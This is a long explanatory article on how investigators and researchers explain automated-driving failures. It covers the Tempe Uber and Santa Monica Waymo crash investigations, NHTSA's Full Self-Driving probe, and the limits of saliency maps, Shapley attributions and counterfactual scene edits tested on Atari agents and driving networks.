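The NTSB first considered what would have happened if the distracted operator had been attentive. The SUV came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with the woman in clear view about 243 feet ahead. It needed 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking. An attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice her and start braking, depending on whether the operator saw her while still in the curve. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

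The other substitutions changed the software. The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated what its braking would have done in 20 versions of the crash, varying the woman's speed and angle. In 17, the SUV slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the scene on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

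Uber simulated the crash using its September 2018 software. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This is weaker evidence, because Uber's engineers already knew the scene the software had to handle. Several things had also changed at once, as is often the case between software releases. Uber could have tested how much the discarded history mattered by replaying the recorded data with only that rule changed, but the NTSB reported no such test.

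In Miller's notation, these substitutions keep the context u and change the model M. They help answer an alternative question, "why did the car hit her rather than stop?" Engineers can also keep the software and change the scene, as methods that generate counterfactual scenes do.

### Probable cause

The NTSB ends an investigation with a formal finding of probable cause and usually adds contributing factors. In Tempe, it found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators, and its failure to guard against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The board also listed the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

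That statement doesn't mention the discarded tracking history. The board reasoned that an experimental system will make mistakes, so its developer has to provide other protections. Uber had removed several, including the Volvo's emergency braking and the second operator who used to ride in each car, and it rarely reviewed video of the remaining operator. Its software also made no allowance for jaywalkers, though Uber trained operators to handle them.

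Two of the NTSB's six recommendations asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies that test automated cars, and to evaluate those assessments. The other four concerned state permits and Uber's safety management, and none of the six was about code. These recommendations are a sensible way to prevent the next crash, but the NTSB can identify a probable cause correctly and completely, by its own standards, without explaining why the software treated two moments differently.

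### A child in Santa Monica

Waymo made its own comparison with a human driver after one of its cars hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, from behind a stopped Chevrolet Suburban. She had minor injuries.

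The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The company said its peer-reviewed model predicted that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, but it did not identify the model or publish the inputs. Waymo (2022) had released a method for modelling how quickly an attentive driver responds, but it is unclear whether the company used that method here.

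Waymo's comparison addresses an alternative question, namely why the car hit the child at under 6 mph rather than at 14 mph. If the model is right, this was because the car braked sooner or harder than a person would have. The comparison cannot answer a congruent question, such as why this car hit a child when another Waymo on a similar street did not, because only one of the two collisions it compares happened.

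The result also depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Waymo's hypothetical human is in "this same situation", which presumably means arriving at the same place at the same speed, but a careful person might have slowed down before the child appeared. The Pulse of NH's *Federal officials investigate after Waymo self-driving vehicle strikes child near elementary school* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given how close it was to a school at drop-off time. When it opened the case, NHTSA (2026) noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

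Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. By Waymo's figures, the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph or less before impact, so that amount was at least 17² − 6², or 253. The square of 15 is 225, so a car going just 2 mph slower that began braking at the same place would have stopped before it reached the point of impact.

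The local site Santa Monica Next suggested that the Waymo had probably been speeding, because school zones there have a 15 mph limit. The NTSB placed the collision in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. A car going 17 mph covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The Waymo had just turned out of a junction with a stop sign, and its speed inside the slower zone is not public. The NTSB's facts are preliminary, and it has not yet determined a probable cause.

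### When there are no separate modules

In Tempe, investigators could trace the error through named stages because one part of Uber's software passed its classification of an object to the next. A driving system can instead be a single neural network that turns camera images directly into driving decisions. Tesla has described how its Full Self-Driving (FSD) system drives in cities this way since version 12, released in 2024. FSD is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise at all times.

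Much of the Tempe method would still work after this change. Investigators would still have the video, the company's records, and data on the car's movements and the driver's actions. They could compare the car with an attentive driver or with an earlier release of the software, because those comparisons treat the software as a whole. They could also replay a recording through the stored network with one thing in the recording changed.

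They would not have the intermediate steps. A single network doesn't have to produce anything that corresponds to "bicycle, no tracking history". Developers can also train it to output labels, such as the traffic lights drawn on the driver's screen, but the driving decision may not depend on those labels. The car could run a red light that the screen shows correctly.

NHTSA faces this difficulty in its investigation of FSD (PE25012), which opened on 7 October 2025 and covers about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. In most incidents, the car ran a red light or entered a lane meant for oncoming traffic. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car had apparently stopped completely before driving into the junction.

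Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA concluded that the problem might be repeatable. If so, something about the place, such as the position of the lights, the lane layout or the map data, probably matters. Joppa would then be a good starting point for a congruent question: why does FSD run this light but stop at others? But local police were helping NHTSA, so it may have been more likely to hear about incidents there. NHTSA has not published how many cars stopped there correctly with FSD engaged.

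NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem at that intersection, but the details are not public. If Tesla only corrected a map entry, it could have stopped the violations in Joppa without learning whether other intersections share the fault.

On 3 December 2025, NHTSA demanded details from Tesla in its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from the company and 4 media reports. For each incident, Tesla had to provide the software and map versions, logs, video and recordings of the car's screen. For each crash, it also had to provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including FSD's classification of the traffic signals, any conflict with the map, the planned manoeuvre and the driver's inputs.

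These demands fit a system built from modules better than they fit a single network. Tesla can report what the screen showed and what path the car planned, but it may have no record that connects the two. NHTSA was right to ask about conflicts between what FSD indicates and what it plans to do. It also asked for the miles driven with FSD engaged, but not for comparable recordings of cars that waited at the same lights.

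NHTSA granted Tesla's request for more time, moving the deadline for ten of the eleven questions from 19 January to 23 February 2026 (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could then process about ten incidents a week, so it expected to ask for a second extension.

The investigation was still open in March 2026, according to the news site Electrek, and neither NHTSA nor Tesla appears to have announced a recall or a closure since. It appears to have remained a preliminary evaluation. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that NHTSA must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. A separate investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility moved to an engineering analysis in March.

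### What recorders must store

Federal rules require far less than NHTSA requested. Part 563 of Title 49 applies to cars whose manufacturers choose to fit an event data recorder. Its basic standard requires the recorder to store speed, accelerator use and whether the brake was on, twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. An amendment of December 2024 increases this to ten times a second for 20 seconds, and originally gave most manufacturers until September 2027 to comply. Neither version requires the recorder to store camera images, object classes, planned paths or whether an automated system was driving.

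This kind of recorder only has to save data after the car's speed changes by about 5 mph within 0.15 seconds, or after an event such as an airbag deployment. The Tempe crash might not have met either condition, because the airbags did not deploy and the SUV was still traveling at 37 mph 0.7 seconds after the impact. A car that runs a red light without hitting anything, as in most of the incidents in the Tesla file, would not meet them either. But California requires driverless cars such as Waymo's to keep at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision.

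Investigators therefore depend mainly on logs that companies keep for their own purposes. These logs can settle important questions, such as whether a driver overrode Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in a fatal crash, which the NTSB confirmed in July 2026 (Campbell 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). The public sees much less than investigators do. After a Tesla ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed an 82-year-old man, the company's data confirmed that driver assistance was on, but Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, could not say whether it was FSD or Tesla's older Autopilot. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found that redactions in the federal records left similar gaps.

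## Feature attribution tested on Atari-playing agents

A single neural network that turns images into actions leaves no log of named stages. Feature attribution tries to fill part of that gap by scoring how much each part of an input contributed to an output. For a policy that takes images as input, researchers usually draw the scores as a coloured overlay called a saliency map.

Much of the early work used policies, called agents, that play Atari video games. These agents learn from raw pixels, and the games take little computing power to run. An experimenter can also test whether an explanation is correct by editing a game and watching what the agent does next.

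### What the scores mean

The simplest score is a gradient. If f(x) is the network's output for some action and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, then the saliency of that pixel is

Sᵢ = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

A high score means that a tiny change in the pixel would change the output quickly. Gradients tend to be noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image several times and averages the results. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 20 noisy copies. The averaged score still covers only small changes, which is its main limitation. If a driving policy is already almost certain to brake, dimming a few pixels of a stop arm may make no difference, so the arm gets a low score even if the car would drive on without it.

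Perturbation saliency makes a larger change. Sam Greydanus and colleagues introduced a version for Atari agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017). It blurs a small patch of the screen and measures how far the output moves. If I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy and M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it, then the altered frame I′ and the score S are

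I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here π(I) is the list of raw values that the network converts into action probabilities. A high score means the policy's output depends on detail in that patch. Because the difference is squared, the score does not show which action the detail favoured.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In feature attribution the n features of the input are the players, and v(C) is the policy's output when it knows only the features in the set C. The score of feature i is

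φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i. Imagine revealing the features to the policy one at a time. The score is the average change in output at the moment feature i appears, taken over every possible order. The scores always add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known. A feature that never changes the output gets zero.

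The difficult part is v(C), because a policy trained on complete observations has no defined action for incomplete ones. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) presents a framework called SVERL. To fill in the missing features, SVERL averages the policy's action probabilities over all the states that the policy visits in normal operation and that match the known features.

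Their example is a car that follows road signs. The first sign has an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles, and the car turns right. The second has an arrow to the left and a distance of 2 miles, and the car turns left. With neither feature known, the probability of turning right is 0.5, the average over the two signs. At the first sign, knowing either feature is enough to identify the sign and raise the probability to 1. The arrow and the distance therefore each get an attribution of 0.25, even if the car obeys only the arrow.

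An alternative is to fill in each missing feature independently of the known ones. The arrow then gets 0.5 and the distance gets zero, which is correct if the car ignores distance. But this calculation uses the policy's response to a sign with a right arrow and 2 miles, which the car never encounters. Beechey and colleagues prefer their own method because a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. However, their method can credit a feature that the policy doesn't use, which is a serious drawback for somebody looking for a spurious cue.

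SVERL explains a policy's actions separately from their results, because an explanation of one may not explain the other. In the example, turning left at the first sign would have led to the destination by a route of the same length, so the sign influences the action but contributes nothing to the expected reward.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature, so twenty features give more than a million sets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) reduces the computation by training a second network to predict the Shapley values, which makes the explanation itself an estimate.

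### Stories about saliency maps

By the late 2010s, researchers were using saliency maps to make claims about what agents had learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. All 46 equated a bright area of the map with the agent's focus of attention. Forty also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with additional experimental evidence.

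Some of the claims were hard to test. One was that an agent in an underwater game had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could prove that wrong. Another claim was that an agent in a racing game recognised dawn from the colours of the sky and prepared for the next race. An experimenter could test this by changing the sky and seeing whether the agent still prepares.

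Atrey and colleagues proposed that such claims follow a fixed form, naming the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the resulting behaviour. An experimenter can then edit the game to move, remove or change the supposed reason, and check whether the saliency and the behaviour change accordingly.

To test an attribution map, an experimenter has to edit the game's state, not just the screen image. Blurring a patch of the screen produces a picture that the game could never display, and the network's response to it may mean little. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a rebuilt set of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the position of every object and then draws a normal screen from the edited state. They trained agents on two games with one standard learning algorithm, then produced gradient maps, perturbation maps, and a third type made by masking whole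 objects.

### Moving the bricks and changing the score

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A gap through the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the bricks at the top. Saliency maps often highlight the area around a new tunnel, and a popular interpretation was that agents learn to aim at tunnels.

If that explanation were true, the bright area should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks from left to right, first alone and then along with the ball and paddle. Neither version preserved the pattern. When they slid the bricks sideways, saliency on the tunnel weakened as it moved left and strengthened as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left did not restore the symmetry. Saliency evidently depended on where the tunnel was, not just on its presence.

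This counts against the story but does not prove the maps wrong. A Breakout screen and its mirror image are nearly identical cases, but the agent may really have treated them differently, perhaps because most of the tunnels it met in training were on one side. If so, the maps were accurate. The Breakout test compared maps with other maps and did not measure where the paddle went, so it cannot distinguish a misleading map from a policy that treats the two sides differently.

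The second test measured behaviour in Amidar, a game in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, even though the score gives no reason to turn one way or the other. Because Amidar is deterministic, the agent could have memorised a route and used the score to track its progress.

Atrey and colleagues edited the score display in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, froze it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and made it count down. They ran 50 samples and tracked the first 1,000 steps. All four edits changed the agent's reward by varying amounts, typically because the agent died early, but the score's saliency over time was almost the same as in the unedited game. Across the three types of saliency map, the correlation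 between the change in saliency and the change in reward never exceeded 0.29 in absolute value.

The agent did therefore depend on the displayed score, a spurious cue that a map had correctly highlighted. But the maps could not predict how the agent would respond to a given change in the score.

The third test examined a belief people had formed from watching the maps, that enemies become more salient as they approach. If so, the correlation between distance and saliency should have been clearly negative for all five enemies. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlations in the object-masking maps ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies themselves, the correlations shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04, showing almost no relationship between distance and saliency.

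Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but cannot establish an explanation. They tested only two games and one learning algorithm, which is a narrow basis for judging a whole family of methods. Their procedure is a more lasting contribution, since anyone can apply it to a new saliency map.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

*ReShap* (2026) calculated Shapley values for several agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. For one agent, the scores were negligible because it took the same action throughout. This was reasonable, since nothing on the screen was changing the action, but the scores would not help an engineer find out why the agent was stuck.

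In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can use the maps. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred participants saw explanations of the agents' decisions and tried to identify each agent's goal. With saliency maps they were right 22.5% of the time, slightly worse than the 25% expected from guessing. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. Short videos of the agent in similar situations raised accuracy to 53.0%. The test put saliency maps at a disadvantage by asking about a long-term goal when the maps concern only the next action, but debugging often requires people to make that kind of inference.

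*Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. Its method blurs many random patches of the image at once, measures how much the robot's intended action changes, and attributes the change to the blurred patches. It repeats this many times and averages the scores for each patch. The paper then calculates what share of the highest-scoring patches lies in the background, on things such as walls and reflections that play no physical part in the task. This share predicted how well a policy coped with new conditions.

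Atrey and colleagues had asked for this kind of evidence, in which the map leads to a prediction that could have failed. The evidence also depends on a person deciding which parts of the scene are irrelevant, and the scores cover one action at a time on recorded images. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) pointed out that earlier attribution work on robot policies had not measured how an input's effect spreads through later states and actions. In a closed loop, a patch with a small effect on one action can still determine the outcome.

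A more basic obstacle is that nobody knows the true reasons inside a trained network, so there is nothing to check an attribution map against. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) approached this problem in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* by rebuilding the Atari console so that gradient methods can run on it. Their version reproduces all 64 supported games exactly, down to each byte of memory and each pixel. Since every step of the console is known, an attribution that links a pixel to a joystick movement can be checked. So far they have shown that such checks are feasible, but they have not ranked the existing methods. A method that passes might still fail on a learned policy, whose workings are much less orderly than a console's.

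### One contrast, two maps

Suppose a car stopped for one school bus and drove past another, and an engineer has a saliency map for each scene. Each map shows how the output for its scene compares with the output for some baseline, such as a blurred or black image. Placing the maps side by side therefore doesn't give the engineer a direct comparison of the two buses.

A hypothetical case shows what can go wrong. A policy stops (output 1) if a bus has its stop arm out and there is enough daylight to see it, and otherwise drives on (output 0). It encounters two buses in daylight, the first with its arm out and the second with its arm folded in. The usual baseline is a dark scene with no arm out. The table gives the Shapley values.

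| Calculation | Stop arm | Daylight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bus, compared with the dark scene | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second bus, compared with the dark scene | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First map minus second map | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| First bus, compared with the second bus | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting the maps gives daylight half the credit. Daylight helped make the car stop for the first bus, but both buses stood in daylight, so by Lipton's difference condition it cannot explain why the car treated them differently. The last row uses the second bus as the baseline and gives credit only to the arm.

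This works for any Shapley calculation that fills in missing features from the second situation. Swapping a feature for an identical one changes nothing, so every shared feature scores zero. The scores also add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x and x′ are the two situations, and that difference is what a congruent question is about. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) used a related idea to help people overturn an unfavourable automated decision. It found that using similar cases as the baseline made the scores better guides to what a person should change.

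In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) suggest another way to include the contrast in the question. They define a behaviour as any function that assigns a number to a policy, and propose that attribution methods explain that number. For example, the number could be the probability of stopping for the first bus minus the probability of stopping for the second. They have not yet implemented such a method.

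Using a second situation as the baseline works poorly for camera images. If one bus stands a metre further left, almost every pixel differs, and a picture that mixes pixels from both scenes shows a street that could not exist. The calculation makes more sense with features such as "arm out" or "distance to the bus", which somebody has to define and measure. A feature can also score zero and still affect the policy's decision. Daylight scores zero in the last row because it was the same in both situations, but the same policy would have driven past the first bus at night.

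### What attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of attribution methods can be useless for some common purposes. Their theorem concerns a person who wants to know how a model behaves when one feature changes slightly, for example whether the output rises or falls, or whether it reacts at all. The person sees only the attribution scores. The theorem has three main conditions:

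- The method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is also linear, meaning that if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each score depends only on that feature's own function. Shapley-based methods such as SHAP meet both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input.
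- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the small range that the person is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

Under these conditions, no rule that uses the scores to distinguish between two different behaviours the model might have within the range can beat a coin toss, as measured by the sum of its worst-case chances of recognising each behaviour. That sum is at most 1, which a coin toss achieves.

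When a model has a single feature, completeness forces that feature's score to equal f(x) minus the average output on the baseline. A curve can be rising, flat or falling at x and still differ in height by that amount from a distant point. The proof extends this to many features by changing the model far from x, which can give the score any desired value without affecting the model's behaviour near x.

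A worst-case theorem doesn't establish that real networks are this troublesome, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. These networks made single predictions rather than controlling anything, though nothing in the theorem suggests that policies would be easier to explain. *The Attribution Impossibility* raises the separate problem that equally good models can rank correlated features differently.

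Bilodeau and colleagues also suggested a response to their own result, which is to define the task precisely and then query the model directly. For example, one can test whether a model reacts to any of ten pixels in a watermark by changing the pixels and looking at the output. They calculated that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a reaction more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly.

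The congruent question is much narrower. The theorem is damaging because a distant baseline brings in behaviour that the person did not ask about, but here the baseline is the second bus, and the person is asking how its differences from the first affect the output. If the situations differ in only one feature, that feature's score is the difference between the two outputs. If they differ in several, each score is an average over many combinations, and opposite effects can cancel out. An engineer can avoid the averaging by running the policy on every combination. Five differences give 32 versions of the scene, which a computer can run easily, but someone still has to make 32 scenes that could really occur.

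### A traffic sign that changed nothing

An attribution also depends on which output it explains, as a recent example from driving shows. *RAP* (2025) describes a driving planner that learns partly from simplified drawings of traffic scenes, which are much easier to produce than realistic images. The network's encoder turns a drawing or camera image into internal features, which the planner turns into a path. The drawings contain roads and vehicles but no traffic signs.

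In a project reported in Carnegie Mellon University's *Analysis* (2026), students inserted stop signs, speed limit signs and school zone signs into camera images. The planned path barely changed, and at every speed tested, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from that of inserting an object other than a traffic sign. However, the encoder's features looked different when a sign was present. The students concluded that the encoder captured the signs but the planner had never learned to use them.

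A saliency map of the encoder's features could therefore highlight a stop sign when a map of the planned path would not. Only the second map concerns what the car would do. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about robots: finding information inside a network does not establish that the information affects what the robot does.

The evidence that the planner ignored the signs is stronger than the evidence that the encoder recognised them. Any new object changes the pixels and is likely to change the features too, so the encoder may have detected a coloured shape without distinguishing a stop sign from a poster. Inserting a poster of the same size and comparing the features would help settle this. The students also compared single planned paths and did not let the car drive on.

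In another test, the students found that the acceleration input did affect the planner's decisions. They inserted pedestrians into the road and gave the planner a speed of 3 m/s. It planned to stop in 48.61% of scenes when it received the car's recorded acceleration, and in 96.53% of the same scenes when the students changed this input to indicate that the car was already braking at 2 m/s². Braking usually precedes stopping in recorded driving, so the planner may have used acceleration as a spurious cue.

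## Counterfactual scenes for a stop-or-go driving network

The Carnegie Mellon students chose their changes by hand and then checked whether the planned path changed. A counterfactual explanation instead starts from an action the policy did not take and describes a small change to the input that would have led to it. One such explanation is "the network would have moved forward if the traffic light had been green".

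A counterfactual scene can tell an engineer more than a saliency map. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *STEEX* that a saliency map may show that the network used the traffic light when it stopped the car, but not that the red colour was decisive.

### The smallest change that flips the action

Let M be the network, x the original image and y the action that the explanation has to produce. The explanation is the image x′ that minimises

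L(M(x′), y) + λ d(x, x′)

The decision loss L is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that M gives to y, so it is large when that probability is near zero and close to zero when the probability is near one. The distance d measures how far x′ is from x, and the number λ sets how much weight the distance gets. If λ is too large, the search ends at an image so close to the original that the action doesn't flip, and if λ is too small, the search makes unnecessary changes.

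Nothing in this expression requires x′ to look like a street. Most methods for images add that requirement by means of a generator G, a network that turns a list of numbers z, called a latent code, into a realistic picture. The search then runs over codes instead of pixels and minimises

L(M(G(z)), y) + λ d(z₀, z)

where z₀ is the code that reproduces the original image. Only z changes during the search, while M and G stay as they are.

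The choice of distance measure can determine which counterfactual scene is closest to the original. Suppose a hypothetical network scores a scene as 2r + b, where r is the redness of the traffic light and b is the brightness of the brake lights on the car ahead, each between 0 and 1. The network stops if the score is above 2.2. In the original scene both features are 1, so the score is 3 and must fall by at least 0.8 for the network to go.

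| How the search measures distance | Reduction in redness | Reduction in brake lights |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute changes | 0.40 | 0 |
| Sum of the squared changes | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Sum of the absolute changes, with redness counted three times | 0 | 0.80 |

The explanation is the traffic light in the first row, both features in the second and the brake lights in the third, and all three are true of the same network. Adding up absolute changes favours edits to few features, whereas adding up squared changes spreads the edit over several. The weights matter just as much, even if nobody chose them deliberately. Jacob and colleagues added up squared changes over types of region, such as cars and buildings, but noted that their generator may encode each type on a different scale. Those scales therefore affect which region changes.

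### Editing a street image

Three studies from 2022 and 2023 applied this idea to BDD100k, a collection of 100,000 driving scenes. Their image generators are now dated, but the studies show clearly what this kind of search can find. The networks they explained classify which actions are possible from a single image but do not drive, so there is no closed loop.

In *STEEX*, the driving network chose between "move forward" and "stop or slow down". A second network divided each picture into regions of 20 types, and a generator called SEAN redrew the picture from those regions and a separate code for each type. To reverse the decision, the search could change the codes but not the regions. It could turn off a car's brake lights, for example, but could not move or remove the car. More than 99.5% of the edits reversed the decision.

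In one scene where the network had chosen to stop, the edit turned the traffic light green and switched off the brake lights of the car in front. This did not show whether both changes were necessary. Jacob and colleagues repeated the search with only the traffic light free to change. Changing the light alone switched the decision from "stop" to "move forward" even though a stopped car still blocked the way, which would be dangerous on the road.

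Green gleams on building facades could also switch the network's decision from stop to go, and red gleams could switch it from go to stop. The supplement to *STEEX* describes slight changes to the road's texture that may point to another spurious cue. These examples are individual pictures, with no count of how often such edits worked. The generator also redraws the whole scene with slight inaccuracies, so an edit aimed at one region can come with small changes elsewhere.

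In *OCTET*, Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed the fixed outline, so objects can move, appear or vanish. Their generator, BlobGAN, draws a scene from 40 "blobs". Each blob has five numbers for its position, size, proportions and angle, and a further list for its appearance. The distance sums the absolute changes to each blob, which keeps the number of altered objects low. Before each search, Zemni and colleagues adjusted the blobs until the redrawn picture resembled the original and produced similar features inside the decision network, so that redrawing alone was less likely to change the decision.

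In one scene that Zemni and colleagues studied, the car in front seemed to have its brake lights on, but the network did not output "stop". It would have done so if that car had been closer and its brake lights clearer. It would also have done so if a different vehicle had shown brake lights, which the researchers had not expected.

In *SAFE*, Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023) used a saliency map to guide the edits. They trained a generator to turn "stop" scenes into "go" scenes and vice versa, and penalized it for changing pixels with low saliency scores. In one scene the generator faded out the vehicle ahead entirely, which changed the decision from "stop" to "go".

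| | STEEX | OCTET | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | SEAN | BlobGAN | A modified AttentionGAN |
| What the edit had to preserve | The outline of every region | No fixed outline, though a user can restrict the edit to chosen objects | Pixels with low saliency, enforced by a penalty |
| Decisions reversed | Over 99.5% | About 80% to nearly 100%, depending on λ | 93.8% |
| Image size in pixels | 512 × 256 | 512 × 256 | 256 × 128 |

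Similar generators without a saliency map reversed only 55–56% of decisions, so the map clearly helped SAFE. Samadi and colleagues also took the edits to vehicles, pedestrians and signs as evidence that the decision network had learned to use relevant features. This evidence is weak, because the penalty pushes edits towards whatever the map highlights. If the map is misleading, as the Atari experiments suggest it can be, the edits will be too. Samadi and colleagues also reported more realistic images than STEEX and OCTET, but took those methods' scores from papers that used larger images.

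### Edited scenes since 2025

Newer methods often use diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined one with a penalty on changes to spurious features. A separate network had learned to distinguish these features from the causes of the correct label. As the penalty increased, fewer of the edits to pictures of faces reversed the decision. Qiao and colleagues inferred that many of the easy reversals had relied on spurious shortcuts. When the language model GPT-4o graded the edited images, their method scored higher than an earlier one on seven of eight sets of images. On the eighth, the driving scenes, it scored 7.77 out of 10 against 7.86.

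This penalty makes explanations tidier but is unhelpful to anyone investigating unequal treatment. If a green gleam on a building makes the network choose "go", the engineer needs to find that out. Engineers would do better to run the search both with and without the penalty. If adding the penalty greatly reduces the share of decisions the search can reverse, the network may depend on spurious cues.

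All of these methods edit a single image and read a single decision. Finding out what the car would have done next requires the edited scene to continue. The robot benchmark LIBERO-MAX did this in simulation. An engineer could do the same for driving from recorded video with a world model, a network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the car's actions. For example, the engineer could turn a light green in the first frame and let the policy drive on from there.

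The weakness of this approach is that a world model's errors can accumulate in a closed loop, just as a policy's do. A car might stop in the edited scene because the world model mistakenly added a pedestrian. A fair comparison therefore runs both the edited and unedited scenes through the same world model, preferably several times each.

### What sequences add

When a policy acts repeatedly, two states can look alike and yet be many moves apart. The world may also change before the policy gets from one to the other. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore replaced distance between images with the cost of a sequence of actions. From the current state, their program searches for a sequence that leads to a state in which the agent takes the desired action. It minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

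- Reachability is the number of actions in the sequence.
- Fidelity is 1 minus the probability that the agent itself would choose those actions.
- Stochastic certainty is 1 minus the probability that the agent takes the desired action at the end. The program estimates this by simulating the sequence repeatedly.

Despite their names, all three are costs, so a low value is good.

One test used a five-by-five grid in which an agent must shoot a dragon while trees grow back and block its line of fire. Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with a generator that edits the state directly. Only 58% of the generator's states led to the desired action, and 24% broke the rules of the game. RACCER's design guarantees that every state it returns leads to the desired action and obeys the rules, but it found an answer in only 75.4% of cases. In 80 of the 123 cases where it failed, a well-trained agent would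 never have taken the requested action.

When a car is waiting at a school bus, the bus driver folding in the stop arm is a reachable change, but the bus becoming a lorry is not. The restriction to reachable changes makes RACCER good at describing what could happen next, but a poor fit for comparing two past events, because no sequence of actions leads from a bus that stopped on one street on Monday to a bus that stopped on another on Thursday.

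Hart and Knoll (2020), in *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, kept the starting positions and changed how other road users behaved. They trained a policy to merge onto a simulated motorway, but it collided in 48% of attempts. Their program copies the current traffic situation and makes one nearby vehicle brake steadily at 2 m/s², hold its speed or accelerate at 2 m/s², regardless of the traffic around it. The program runs each copy forward for one second, repeats this for the other nearby vehicles, and calculates the share of copies that end in a collision.

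The learned policy could drive only if that share was no higher than a set threshold. Otherwise a conventional rule-based driver took over. With the threshold at zero, the learned policy drove 76% of the time, and the car reached its goal in 99.8% of 250 runs without a collision. A true collision rate of 1% could produce such a result by chance, and the result is partly due to the rule-based driver.

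The same copies can help explain the policy because they show how far its path shifts when each neighbour behaves differently. Hart and Knoll's policy responded to every vehicle around it, while the rule-based cars responded only to the one in front. A similar test could address an open question about the Austin incident of January 2026, in which four vehicles passed the school bus before the Waymo did. Waymo could rerun the recording with those vehicles stopped at the bus's signals and see whether its car still sent a request for remote help.

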